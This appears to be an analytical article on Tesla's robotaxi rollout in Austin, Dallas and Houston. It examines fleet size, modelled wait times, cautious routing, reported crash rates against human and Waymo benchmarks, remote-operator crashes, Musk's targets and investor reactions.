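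These official numbers are a poor guide to how many cars a rider could get. Each company adds and deletes its own cars, so it can list a car before using it or leave a parked one on the list. As IT之家 pointed out, registration does not show where a car will operate or whether it has started carrying passengers. Insurance Journal described the 42 Teslas as "operating as robotaxis", which the register does not show. In the week to 26 May, Robotaxi Tracker recorded only 20 driverless Teslas with passengers, less than half the number Tesla registered two days later.

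The register may also leave out cars that did carry riders. City officials had counted about 50 Teslas in Austin alone, more than Tesla registered in the whole state a few weeks later. Tesla may not have registered all the cars that still ran with safety monitors, or it may have taken some cars out of service in between, but the published totals don't show which.

### Why the nearest car was often far away

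A rider's wait depends on how many cars are free at that moment and how far away the nearest one is. If n free cars are scattered at random over an area A, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is about

½ × √(A ÷ n)

Because of the square root, Tesla would need four times as many free cars to halve the distance. The table applies the formula to Austin's 244 square miles. It assumes that the driving distance is 1.3 times the straight-line distance, that cars average 20 mph, and that the app sends the nearest free car.

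| Free cars in Austin | Average distance to the nearest | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 miles | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 3.5 miles | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 5.5 miles | 22 minutes |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of Tesla's real waits. Cars are not scattered at random, since they end up wherever passengers leave them or Tesla sends them, and riders cluster in busy districts. The formula also doesn't account for the edges of the zone, where a rider can have cars on only one side, so it slightly underestimates waits.

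Waits would have been about 4 minutes only if all 50 cars had been on the road and empty, which was far from normal, at least in the winter. In February, Electrek counted roughly 42 Teslas in Austin but estimated that no more than two dozen were active in a week and that only a few were usually online at once. With two to five free cars, the illustrative calculation gives waits in the range Reuters found. A typical wait of 15 minutes would correspond to about four free cars.

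Robotaxi Tracker uses similar reasoning to estimate Tesla's active fleet. It converts the app's wait estimates at several points into distances, then calculates the smallest number of cars that could produce them. To estimate how many cars are idle, it relies mainly on the shortest wait. A wait of under two or three minutes almost certainly means that a free car is nearby. If the shortest wait is ten minutes or more, the site assumes every car is probably busy. In a zone as large as Austin's, however, a free car could easily be 14 minutes from a rider, so the long waits in the Reuters checks do not prove that all the cars had passengers.

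Riders in some parts of Austin had access to only some of the city's Tesla robotaxis. Insurance Journal reported, citing a post by Ashok Elluswamy, that the driverless cars served only a limited part of the zone until early June. In April, riders elsewhere in the zone could get only cars with monitors.

Waymo had far more cars per square mile than Tesla. Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) put Waymo's Austin fleet at 300 cars over 130 square miles, or 2.3 per square mile. Tesla had 50 cars over 244 square miles, or 0.2 per square mile, about one-eleventh of Waymo's density. If the same share of each fleet were free, Tesla's average pickup distance would be about 3.4 times Waymo's, according to the formula.

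Tesla's expansion of its Austin zone also helps explain why waits were still long after it added cars. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported 20-minute waits with only about ten cars on the road, and a Tesla supporter was already asking for more cars to shorten them. By April 2026 Tesla had about five times as many, but it had spread them over a larger area and opened the service to the public. If the area grows as fast as the number of free cars, the average distance to the nearest one stays the same.

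Distance explains less of the wait in Dallas and Houston. Each zone covered about 24 square miles, so even if only one car were free, it would be 2.4 miles away on average, or about 10 minutes by road. The 13-minute estimate for the Houston reporter's second booking is close to that. The Dallas reporter's 19 minutes would be long enough to cross the whole zone at 20 mph, so his car was more likely finishing another ride or held up in late-afternoon traffic. Distance also does not explain the 36 minutes he spent searching beforehand, because the app was not offering him a car.

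### Why small fleets run out of cars

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out a formula in 1917 for how often callers would find every telephone line busy. It applies equally to taxis. Let c be the number of cars and a the average load, meaning the number of trips that would be under way at once if Tesla accepted every request. The share of requests that find no free car is

(aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᶜ ÷ c!)

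where c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1. For two cars and a load of 1.3, the top is 1.3² ÷ 2 = 0.845 and the bottom is 1 + 1.3 + 0.845 = 3.145, so the service turns away about 27% of requests. That load is quite light. If each trip occupies a car for half an hour, including the drive to the rider, it takes only 2.6 requests an hour.

Larger fleets do much better with the same load per car:

| Cars | Average load | Requests turned away | Share of time each car is busy |
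|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 27% | 48% |
| 5 | 3.25 | 13% | 56% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6% | 61% |
| 20 | 13 | 2% | 64% |

The two-car service turns away more than a quarter of its customers even though its cars stand idle more than half the time, because requests come in bunches. If three people want a ride within the same few minutes, two cars can't serve them all promptly, but both may then stand idle for the next hour. With twenty cars, three requests at once would rarely be a problem. A rider in Houston could therefore have found no car even if few other people were using the service.

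This example matches the 27% of Reuters' Austin checks that found no car only by coincidence. Austin had about 50 Teslas, and nobody outside the company knows how many requests they received. Under the formula, a fleet of 50 would turn away 27% of requests only if demand averaged about 65 trips at once, more than the cars could carry even if none were ever idle. More plausibly, far fewer cars were in service at any one time, or Tesla closed the service altogether for part of the three weeks.

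Erlang's formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, that any free car can serve any rider and that a person who finds no car gives up. The Dallas reporter instead kept trying for 36 minutes. When many riders do that, they compete for each car that becomes free, and a shortage lasts longer than the formula implies.

### How long pickups use up cars

A car on its way to a distant rider can't serve anyone else. At 20 mph, a 6-mile ride, typical of those recorded in Houston's first days, takes 18 minutes. If the car takes 4 minutes to reach the rider, each trip takes 22 minutes in total and the car can complete about 2.7 trips an hour. If it takes 22 minutes to reach the rider, each trip takes 40 minutes and the car can complete only 1.5 an hour, so the same fleet carries little more than half as many passengers.

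A shortage of free cars can make itself worse. When few cars are free, the app sends them farther to pick up riders, so they stay occupied for longer and even fewer are free for the next rider. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2017), by the economists Juan Camilo Castillo, Dan Knoepfle and Glen Weyl, analysed this problem using data from Uber. It argued that drivers sent on "wild goose chases" after distant customers earn less, and some leave, which worsens the shortage. Higher fares at busy times prevent this by reducing requests until enough cars are idle again.

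Tesla has no drivers who might leave, but the rest of the mechanism applies to its cars. Its low introductory fares would have made the problem more likely by attracting riders when it already had too few cars. A company can also limit the problem by refusing requests when the nearest car is too far away. Tesla's "high service demand" message may have been a way of doing this. A Bloomberg reporter in Austin got the message and could not book a ride, according to Insurance Journal, but Tesla has not explained what triggers it.

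Slow driving, like a long pickup, keeps a car unavailable to other riders. The Dallas reporter's 5-mile trip to City Hall occupied a car for up to 54 minutes, with 19 for the pickup and nearly 35 for the ride. Robotaxi Tracker counted three cars in Dallas in late April. If the fleet was still that size, the trip occupied a third of it for that time.

### Charging, opening hours and demand

Cars also leave service to be charged and cleaned. Musk told investors in April that the robotaxis were using Tesla's existing charging stations and service centres but would eventually need their own, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla had filed plans to add a "robocar" wash and chargers to a service centre in Austin for more than $2 million. It was also seeking permits for a 35,000-square-foot hub near Dallas to clean and check the cars daily. Until such sites opened, a car might have been out of service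 longer each time it charged.

In a tiny fleet, one car on a charger makes a large difference. If one of the two cars in the example is charging while the load stays at 1.3, the share of requests the service turns away rises from 27% to 57%. Reuters' testers could not distinguish this from a busy evening, because riders see the same messages either way.

Opening hours affect Robotaxi Tracker's availability figures more than they affect the Reuters results, which covered only morning through evening. If Tesla still closed from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., the tracker, which counts those hours, would record at least four hours of unavailability every day. A service that had cars 73% of the time during its 20 opening hours would be recorded as available 61% of the whole day.

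That adjustment is too small to explain the 19% availability that the tracker recorded over two days in February. But the February figure is not a good guide to availability in the spring, because Reuters' April checks found cars far more often. In May, Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* cited those checks but also repeated that availability was "below 20%" without giving a measurement date.

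Demand is the hardest cause to assess because Tesla did not publish the number of ride requests in any of the three cities. The new service may have drawn many people who only wanted to try it, and its low fares and lack of a waiting list would have added to demand. But the "high service demand" notice that the Dallas reporter saw at 4:55 p.m. does not necessarily mean that many people wanted a ride. If Dallas had three cars and one was charging, two other passengers would have been enough to leave none for him.

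## Did caution about safety explain the slow routes and distant drop-offs?

Caution probably explains much of what went wrong on the Dallas reporter's rides, but Tesla never commented on them, so this is an inference. Besides the long wait, the car avoided the expressway, stopped about 15 minutes' walk from addresses inside the published service area, and missed the same left turn four times. Tesla came closest to explaining this three weeks before the story appeared, when Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, its head of self-driving, spoke to investors.

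### What Tesla told investors in April

Tesla held its quarterly call on 22 April 2026, four days after it started its robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston. According to Alvarez's transcript, Musk said in his opening remarks that the limiting factor for expansion was "really rigorous validation; making sure things are completely safe". He later described Tesla's approach to the rollout as "very cautious".

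Elluswamy said Tesla's validation uses a large fleet of test cars across the United States. When a person in one of them intervenes, he said, the company works out, partly by simulation, what would have happened otherwise. It uses the results to decide whether to expand. Tesla also collects data from customers' cars, which had driven almost 10 billion miles on Full Self-Driving.

Tesla needed this indirect evidence because its driverless robotaxis had not driven far enough for their own record to prove much. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a major collision every 699,000 miles. A fleet with that collision rate would have an e^(−N ÷ 699,000) chance of driving N miles without one, which falls to 5% at about 2.1 million miles. A fleet with no major collisions would therefore have to drive that far before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than average. Tesla's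 driverless cars had covered only a little over 380,000 miles by July, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

On the April call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked which safety measures had given Tesla the confidence to expand. After Elluswamy answered, Musk added that much of what held back wider deployment was "actually not safety issues but convenience issues". He said the car "gets paranoid and gets stuck" because "it's programmed for maximum safety".

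Musk's examples were cars that were too cautious to cross railways and cars that waited at a traffic light stuck on red. In Austin, about a dozen robotaxis had queued in a left-turn lane behind a bus that a Waymo had hit. Others had gone into "literal infinite loops", circling the block because construction had closed the road they needed to turn into. Elluswamy said another problem was cars dropping people off at "slightly incorrect locations".

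Musk had named safety validation as the limiting factor at the start of the call and played down safety issues at the end. The two statements conflict less than they seem to. A car stops when its software estimates that the risk is above some threshold. If Tesla lowers the threshold, the car will crash less often but make more needless stops. Only software that is better at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones can reduce both. Tesla could presumably eliminate many "convenience issues" right away by raising the threshold, but the cars would then crash more often, so the needless stops are partly a safety problem too.

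Musk said it would not be right to deploy driverless cars on a very large scale while Tesla was still developing major safety improvements to the software. He expected the next big version by early 2027.

### How outsiders read the same faults

Morgan Stanley was fairly optimistic. According to Molla, in *Morgan Stanley says robotaxis could help Tesla sell more cars*, the bank's analysts visited Tesla's Texas factory before the Dallas and Houston launches and saw improvements in tricky pickups and drop-offs, where Tesla has less data from its customers. An owner's car rarely has to find a stranger at the kerb or choose a legal place to drop one off. On this view, more robotaxi trips should supply the missing data.

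On the day the Reuters story appeared, Electrek argued that the inconveniences came from a system that could not safely scale. In its view, Tesla kept the fleet small because more cars would mean more crashes, and kept the cars off freeways and out of difficult areas because it didn't trust them there.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies self-driving cars, told Bloomberg in June that the faults Musk had listed likely showed the technology was not ready. Insurance Journal quoted him as saying Tesla was "clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies". Smith and Musk both describe a company that holds its cars back because it isn't sure of them, but Musk presents this as prudence, while Smith sees it as evidence against the product.

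### The avoided freeway

Electrek said that the choice of surface streets "isn't a routing bug" and that Tesla's camera-based system is more confident at low speeds, but gave no evidence from the company. The trip began shortly before 6 p.m., so the software could also have been avoiding a traffic jam.

Other rides provide better evidence. In July, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) noted that Tesla had not yet used higher-speed routes without an employee in the car. When Chris Ramos's robotaxi ended up on a highway by mistake, it looked for a place to pull over, as it might if Tesla had not cleared it to use that road.

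A cautious company would have good reason to keep driverless cars off freeways. A car that can't handle a situation can usually stop on a city street without much danger, but stopping on a freeway is dangerous. A car at 65 mph also has nearly five times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

A shortage of data is a poor explanation for why the car avoided the freeway. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) cites figures from Tesla's own safety reports showing that roughly 60% of customers' Full Self-Driving miles were on highways. Tesla had plenty of highway experience, but with a driver ready to take over. The avoided freeway therefore fits Smith's reading and Musk's remark about validation much better than Morgan Stanley's reading. It doesn't match Musk's "convenience issues", because the car was not stuck and completed its route slowly but without trouble.

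### The restricted part of downtown

The support agent had called the area around City Hall "restricted". On the other two downtown trips, the app showed the distant drop-off points in advance, so something had ruled out closer stopping places before the car set off rather than on arrival.

Elluswamy's phrase "slightly incorrect locations" hardly describes a drop-off that leaves a walk of three-quarters of a mile. Morgan Stanley's reading implies that the car lacked practice at drop-offs, but such a car would more likely stop across the street or at the wrong entrance. According to Electrek, the system had identified these areas as beyond what it could safely handle. That is possible, but Tesla's staff could equally have drawn the boundary by hand, perhaps because the areas lacked legal stopping places or because the city requested it.

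The most likely explanation is that Tesla opened the whole zone on its map before it had finished validating all of it. This would fit Musk's account of the expansion and the agent's comment that the service was still in beta. It would also mean that the map showed a larger service area than Tesla's own safety limits allowed. Caution would not excuse that, because Tesla could have marked the restricted area on the map.

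### The missed left turn

The missed turn is the Dallas fault that most closely matches what Musk described. He had told investors about cars that tried to turn, went around the block and tried again, and the reporter's car did the same thing four times. But construction had closed the road in Musk's example, while the Dallas turn was open.

The "do not enter" signs at the adjacent off-ramp may have deterred the car. Caution makes sense there, because a wrong turn could send the car up the ramp into oncoming traffic, while another trip around the block adds a few minutes. But most human drivers would see that the signs applied to the ramp. If the signs were the cause, the car was cautious because it had misinterpreted the junction, so Musk's and Smith's interpretations could both be right.

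Electrek wrote that a remote attendant "eventually helped", which goes further than the Reuters account.

### The crash record in Austin

According to Reuters, Tesla had reported 15 Austin crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, since August 2025. Operators have to report even minor incidents. Most of the 15 involved no injuries, but in one, a person went to hospital. That case happened in July, so "since August" must refer to when Tesla filed the reports. Tesla was the only operator to ask NHTSA to redact all details.

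That changed within days. On 15 May, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported that Tesla had published its descriptions of all 17 crashes filed by then. The total was higher than Reuters', probably because it included two crashes from March. Insurance Journal mentioned the same 17 incidents in June.

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) covers 17 crashes. In eight, someone else ran into the Tesla, usually while it was stopped. In two, a remote employee was driving. In the other seven, the Tesla was driving itself. It hit a dog that had run into the road, touched a kerb after a puncture, and clipped or backed into a tow truck, a trailer hitch, a pole, another kerb and a metal chain. The average speed across the 17 crashes was 5.9 mph, and a safety monitor was on board each time.

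Most of the crashes were trivial, and Electrek, a frequent critic of Tesla's secrecy, acknowledged that the details made the company look better. But some are hard to reconcile with a car "programmed for maximum safety". A robotaxi in Austin drove into a chain across a car-park entrance at 6 mph in September 2025, and one in Dallas did the same at 5 mph in May 2026. The software could be too cautious about a harmless junction and still not cautious enough about a thin obstacle. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) notes that Waymo recalled its software over a similar problem.

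William White, the Austin police lieutenant who oversees the safety of self-driving cars in the city, told Reuters that Tesla had had no major crashes or traffic citations there and generally answered the city's questions. But he was concerned about speeding, because the cars consistently went 5 mph over the limit on test rides in 2025. Tesla told him that keeping up with traffic was safer, and he replied that the police would never advocate programming cars to speed.

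Tesla may be right about the flow of traffic, but the exchange makes it harder to describe the cars as too timid, because here Tesla's idea of safety made them drive faster. The clean record on citations may not have lasted long. In June, the investor Cathie Wood said Tesla had received a $75 ticket on a robotaxi ride she took.

### Had nobody been hurt?

Transcripts of Musk's claim about injuries differ. In Alvarez's version, Musk said Tesla did not want "a single accident or injury with the expansion of Robotaxi" and had "not had a single one to date". Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and Electrek both have "a single accidental injury" instead. The difference matters because by April Tesla had reported more than a dozen accidents but only two injuries.

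If Musk meant the whole robotaxi service, he was wrong in either version. The hospital case dates from July 2025, nine months before the call. A Model Y was moving forward at 2 mph in a right-turn lane, giving way to other traffic, when an SUV hit it from behind. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) reported that Tesla first filed the crash as property damage only, then changed it in December to a minor injury with hospitalisation. The crash description mentions only the evaluation, so "hospitalisation" may make the injury sound worse than it was. The other injury, also in July 2025, was minor and happened when an employee driving a car remotely hit a fence.

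Musk may have meant only driverless rides. Later in the call, he said there had been no injuries "with the Unsupervised FSD and Robotaxi expansion". In that sense, the claim was accurate on 22 April. All 17 crashes up to March happened with a monitor on board, and Motorhead found the first driverless crashes in the data for May.

The same applies to Elluswamy, who told investors that Tesla had "zero incidents" and that its NHTSA filings showed this. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026) took him to mean only the driverless fleet, though its headline left that out. He had been asked about robotaxi safety in light of recent NHTSA filings, which reported many incidents. An investor who didn't know how Tesla divided its fleet could easily have misunderstood him.

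The narrower claim remained true until at least the summer. In September, a robotaxi in Dallas carrying two riders hit a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks, and one of them reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla classified this crash, too, as a minor injury with hospitalisation in its report to NHTSA.

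### Is one crash per 57,000 miles a bad record?

Electrek based its argument that Tesla could not safely scale on a crash rate it had calculated in February. Tesla had reported 14 crashes by then. It had also disclosed about 700,000 paid miles up to November, from which Electrek estimated 800,000 by mid-January, or about 57,000 miles per crash. Tesla's safety report puts the average American driver at one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often. The comparison spread widely, and *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) repeated it in Fortune.

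The result depends heavily on the yardstick:

| What the figure counts | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, all reported crashes to mid-January 2026 | 57,000 |
| Waymo, all reported crashes | 98,000 |
| Average US driver, minor collisions | 229,000 |
| Average US driver, crashes reported to police | about 500,000 |
| Average US driver, major collisions | 699,000 |

Electrek estimated that Tesla's crash rate was about eight times worse than human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. The blogger DSHR (2026) quoted an article that estimated Tesla was nine times worse than human drivers, based on nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles, but thought the article was a little too harsh.

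Applied to EV Powered's figure for Waymo, the same method would suggest that Waymo crashes more than twice as often as human drivers. Yet Electrek itself cited independent research that found Waymo had 80% fewer crashes causing injury. The method makes even a much safer service look dangerous because robotaxi companies must report incidents that few people would report to anyone, such as a kerb touched at 2 mph or a mirror clipped by a passing pedicab. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't tell the police about 60% of crashes that only damage property.

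The figure of 229,000 miles is an estimate, not a direct count of minor collisions among American drivers. Tesla says it started from federal estimates of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, then multiplied them by the ratio of minor to major collisions among Teslas that people drove themselves, about three to one. If other drivers have a different ratio, the benchmark is off by the same proportion.

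Electrek's calculation also has a mismatch. If "paid miles" are miles with a paying passenger, they exclude the driving between rides, but at least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger on board. Counting only the five to seven crashes that involved or might have involved a passenger gives one crash per 114,000 to 160,000 miles, which is still worse than the human benchmark but much closer to it.

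Other differences favour Tesla, so correcting for them would make its record look worse. As Electrek pointed out, the safety monitors probably prevented some crashes. The Office of Senator Markey noted in a letter about Tesla's statistics that the average American car is much older than a new Model Y and has fewer safety features. A benchmark of new cars would probably be harder to beat. The safety specialist Philip Koopman had similar objections to how Tesla used its benchmark to promote Full Self-Driving, and in *New Tesla FSD safety data* he called the document "marketing puffery".

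A comparison with Waymo is fairer, since both companies report under the same rules. Tesla's crash rate was about 1.7 times Waymo's. But Tesla had only 14 crashes, so the 95% range for its rate runs from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, which just includes Waymo's rate. The difference could be due to chance, although Waymo's cars had no one in them to intervene.

### When remote staff drove the cars

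Tesla had told Senator Markey's office that remote staff take control only as a last resort. Its crash reports show what sometimes happened when they did. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five such crashes by October:

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
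| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

Only the two incidents from before the Reuters tests were among the 17 reported by June. All five speeds were below the 10 mph limit that Tesla had told the senator about.

The data include only crash reports, so Lambert's point that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision does not show how often takeovers lead to crashes. Tesla does not disclose how many takeovers occur. Five crashes could be a terrible record for 20 takeovers or a good one for 20,000.

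Remote driving is difficult. In WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*, independent researcher Noah Goodall said the first two crashes raised questions about how much the remote drivers could see and how long the signal was delayed. At 9 mph, a car would travel almost 7 feet during a half-second delay. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stuck car at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

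These crashes also undercut Musk's distinction between convenience and safety. According to Motorhead, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over in four of the five crashes. By Musk's distinction, a stuck car is a "convenience issue," but the attempts to free these cars caused crashes, including one in July 2025 that injured someone. The SUV that hit the creeping Model Y that month may be another example, since Electrek raised the possibility that overly cautious driving makes rear-end collisions more likely.

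### Crashes as the fleet grew

Electrek had argued in May that Tesla could not expand much until its crash rate improved dramatically. Tesla expanded anyway later in the year, which provides a rough test of that claim. On the July call, Elluswamy said the driverless fleet had experienced no "notable" incidents, and that any reported ones involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) described the two latest reports, which matched his account. His account did not match the crashes in which a Dallas car drove into a chain in May and a remote employee drove a Houston car into a stump.

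Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes by the end of September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. It concluded that crashes were rising faster than mileage, but the published mileage suggests they were rising more slowly. Tesla announced 380,000 miles in July, and the nine crashes by the end of that month come to about one per 42,000 miles. The fleet had driven nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, so the 15 crashes in August and September come to roughly one per 107,000 miles.

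With so few crashes, some of that improvement could be luck, and the two mileage totals may not count the same driving. Tesla then added the two-seat Cybercab, which crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without the Cybercab's mileage, its crash rate can't be compared with the Model Y's.

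## Did the findings contradict what investors said about the expansion?

The findings undercut the highest hopes for the service but do not contradict most of what analysts said about the April launch. Reuters contrasted its test rides with the "momentum" that "some investors" had seen in the expansion to Dallas and Houston, but did not name those investors. The recorded praise from that time came mainly from bank analysts, who said Tesla had made progress, which could be true even if its taxi service was poor.

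### Praise and doubt before the results

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Dallas and Houston on Saturday 18 April and reported its quarterly results the following Wednesday. The most quoted comment between those dates came from Andrew Percoco of Morgan Stanley. According to Benzinga's *Tesla Robotaxi Launches In Dallas, Houston Represent ‘Tangible Progress’*, he saw "tangible progress" at a time of growing doubt about Tesla's timeline. He also called the launch a "material evolution" from Austin, where safety monitors had ridden in the cars for months.

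Benzinga wrote that Percoco released his note on Sunday, which was 19 April. Blockchain.News' *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxi Launch in Houston and Dallas Marks Tangible Progress* (2026) dates it to 20 April, but that page summarises a social-media post about the note and is timestamped 1:46 a.m. that day. Sunday is almost certainly right, because the note must already have been circulating by then.

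Percoco argued that a successful robotaxi service could start a "flywheel" by speeding up the development of driverless software for customers' cars. That software would help Tesla sell more cars at better margins and so pay for its work on AI and robots. Although he was pleased with the launch, he kept his rating at Equalweight, which is neutral, and his price target at $415, less than 4% above the last closing price before the launch. The bank's target had been $425 in December 2025, according to Yahoo Finance's *Tesla Stock In Focus*.

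Alexander Perry of BofA Securities was more positive, writing on 21 April that he was "encouraged" by the expansion and repeating his buy rating and $460 price target (Subramanian, 2026, *Robotaxi rollout, mega capex spending in focus*). He expected Tesla to disrupt ride-hailing and win part of a market he estimated at more than $1 trillion.

Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, one of Tesla's best-known supporters on Wall Street, had a $600 price target for the stock. According to Yahoo Finance's *Tesla's robotaxi roll-out and AI roadmap to steal the show*, he expected robotaxis to attract the most attention on the earnings call, with optimists and pessimists divided over how quickly the business would develop. He had claimed in an earlier note that autonomy could add up to $1 trillion to Tesla's value. The note probably dates from January, because Molla described it in *Wedbush’s Dan Ives predicts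 Tesla FSD penetration will rise* when only two or three cars in Austin were driverless. Molla objected that Ives treated Tesla's success as inevitable and did not explain how it would happen.

Two named investors were critical. Ross Gerber, of the investment firm Gerber Kawasaki, called the expansion a distraction from results he expected to be below average, according to Benzinga's *Ross Gerber Reiterates FSD Refund Demand*. Andriyanto reported in *Tesla Robotaxi Hits Dallas and Houston Before Q1 Earnings* that Gerber accused Tesla of trying to "kick the can down the road". Gary Black of The Future Fund lamented Tesla's lack of progress in self-driving.

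Other shareholders were impatient too. One with 275,000 shares, worth over $100 million, asked on Tesla's investor platform why the rollout was so slow, according to Longport's *It's Tesla Earnings Night Again*. Small investors on the social network Stocktwits were far more cheerful. The site's measure of their mood was "extremely bullish" on the day of the results, so they may be the closest match for the investors Reuters had in mind.

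Gerber was wrong about the results, which slightly beat expectations, but others also noticed the timing. Joann Muller of Axios wrote that Tesla "no doubt" wanted to show investors progress before it reported earnings. Electrek said the timing repeated January's, when Tesla started driverless rides in Austin days before its previous earnings call. Tesla did it again in July, announcing the day before its next results that it had opened in Tampa and Orlando.

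Three launches in a row came just before earnings, so the timing was probably deliberate, but a launch timed for investors can still put real cars on the road. Electrek's better evidence was that Robotaxi Tracker had recorded availability of 0% to 2% in the two new cities over 24 hours that weekend. Anyone who checked the site could have seen three weeks before the Reuters story that cars were hard to get.

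### Why a few cars mattered to a $1.6 trillion company

Tesla's market value was $1.6 trillion when Reuters published its test rides, more than five times that of any other carmaker. Much of that value depended on the belief that Tesla would soon run a vast fleet of robotaxis. Morgan Stanley's price target of $415 a share included only $45, or 11%, for the core car business, according to the Miami Herald. Most of the rest reflected the bank's expectations for software, robotaxis, energy and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In the bank's most optimistic scenario, where "everything works", the shares would be worth $826.

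Investors could not yet check those expectations against robotaxi profits. Musk told them on the April call that the business would probably "not be super material this year". They had to rely on other signs, such as the number of cities and cars, and whether the cars could run without an employee on board. That is why several banks wrote notes about a launch with a handful of cars, too small to affect Tesla's revenue.

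### Musk's targets

In July 2025, Musk predicted that robotaxis would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, and he named California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida as the next states, according to Insurance Journal. He also said the service would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate", according to Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout*. At the end of 2025, Tesla's only robotaxis with nobody at the wheel were still in Austin, where about 0.3% of Americans live.

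On 22 April 2026, Musk told investors of a more modest hope, that driverless Teslas, including robotaxis, would be running in "a dozen or so states" that December. This is hard to compare with the earlier target. A service covering all of the 12 most populous states would have reached nearly 60% of Americans, based on the 2020 census. But Tesla could also count a state after opening one small suburban zone there, like the one in Houston.

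The table compares these and other targets with what happened. The seven metropolitan areas come from an investor presentation that CTV News described, and the count of states comes from Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

| Date of forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Robotaxis material to Tesla's profits by mid-2026 | Musk moved this to 2027 |
| April 2025 | "Millions of Teslas operating autonomously" in the second half of 2026 | Texas listed 1,507 Tesla robotaxis in November |
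| July 2025 | Half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin only, with monitors |
| January 2026 | Seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June | Three by mid-July |
| April 2026 | "A dozen or so states" by the end of 2026 | Driverless rides in two, Texas and Florida, by 19 November |

Tesla missed every target whose deadline had passed, and with six weeks left it was about ten states short of the latest one. A list of the cities it served was enough to show that it had fallen behind schedule. The Reuters test rides showed that the list also overstated the service, because a city could be on it even though cars there were rarely available and did not stop near City Hall.

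### What analysts said after the call

The optimism of the weekend had faded by 23 April. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair described the earnings call as "low energy" and Musk as unusually cautious about his favourite subjects, Reuters reported. They called the rollout "far slower than expected". Barclays pointed to Tesla's "nominal number of driverless vehicles" and said investors were waiting for a much larger increase.

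Morgan Stanley also wrote after the call that robotaxis were "progressing slower than investor expectations", which limited how far the shares could rise in the near term. Four days earlier, Percoco had seen tangible progress. The two statements are compatible, since a service can grow and still fall behind schedule.

Seth Goldstein of Morningstar thought Tesla was right to be careful because "the stakes are very high". Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research expected investors to excuse missed targets as long as Tesla showed in a few markets that the business was "scalable".

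Price targets remained far apart. Ives kept his at $600, according to *Dan Ives Says Tesla Is ‘Morphing Into A Physical AI Stalwart’* (Paul, 2026). Colin Langan of Wells Fargo kept his at $125 and did not expect meaningful robotaxi revenue before 2027. Both had seen the same results and the same launch. Their targets differed almost fivefold largely because they disagreed about what Tesla's newer businesses would earn years later, and a few days of service in two cities could not settle that.

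### How the shares moved

Tesla's shares fell after the launch, and fell further after the results:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | First driverless rides for the public in Austin | $449.36 | +4% |
| 17 April | Last trading day before the Dallas and Houston launch | $400.62 | +3.0% |
| 20 April | First trading day after the launch | $392.50 | −2.0% |
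| 22 April | Results, published after the close | about $387.50 | – |
| 23 April | First trading day after the results | $373.60 | −3.6% |

The January figures come from Asianet Newsable. Andriyanto gave the $400.62 price without a date, but it must be Friday's close, because a 2.03% fall from it gives the $392.50 that Benzinga reported for Monday. The 22 April price is likewise calculated from the next day's fall.

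Tesla's shares had risen nearly 15% in the week before the launch, according to Invezz's *Tesla stock slips 2% on Monday after last week's rally* (2026). Tesla announced the expansion on Saturday, after the rally, so the announcement doesn't explain the rise. Invezz linked it to a broad market recovery as oil prices eased, while Subramanian pointed to optimism about Tesla's AI5 chip.

Tesla's shares fell 2% on Monday, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies slipped 0.2%. Invezz attributed Tesla's fall to caution before the results. Some investors may have bought because of Dallas and Houston, but others sold more heavily. The first driverless rides in Austin, by contrast, had coincided with a 4% gain. Doing the same in two more cities may have seemed less important because Tesla had already shown that it could run a car without a monitor.

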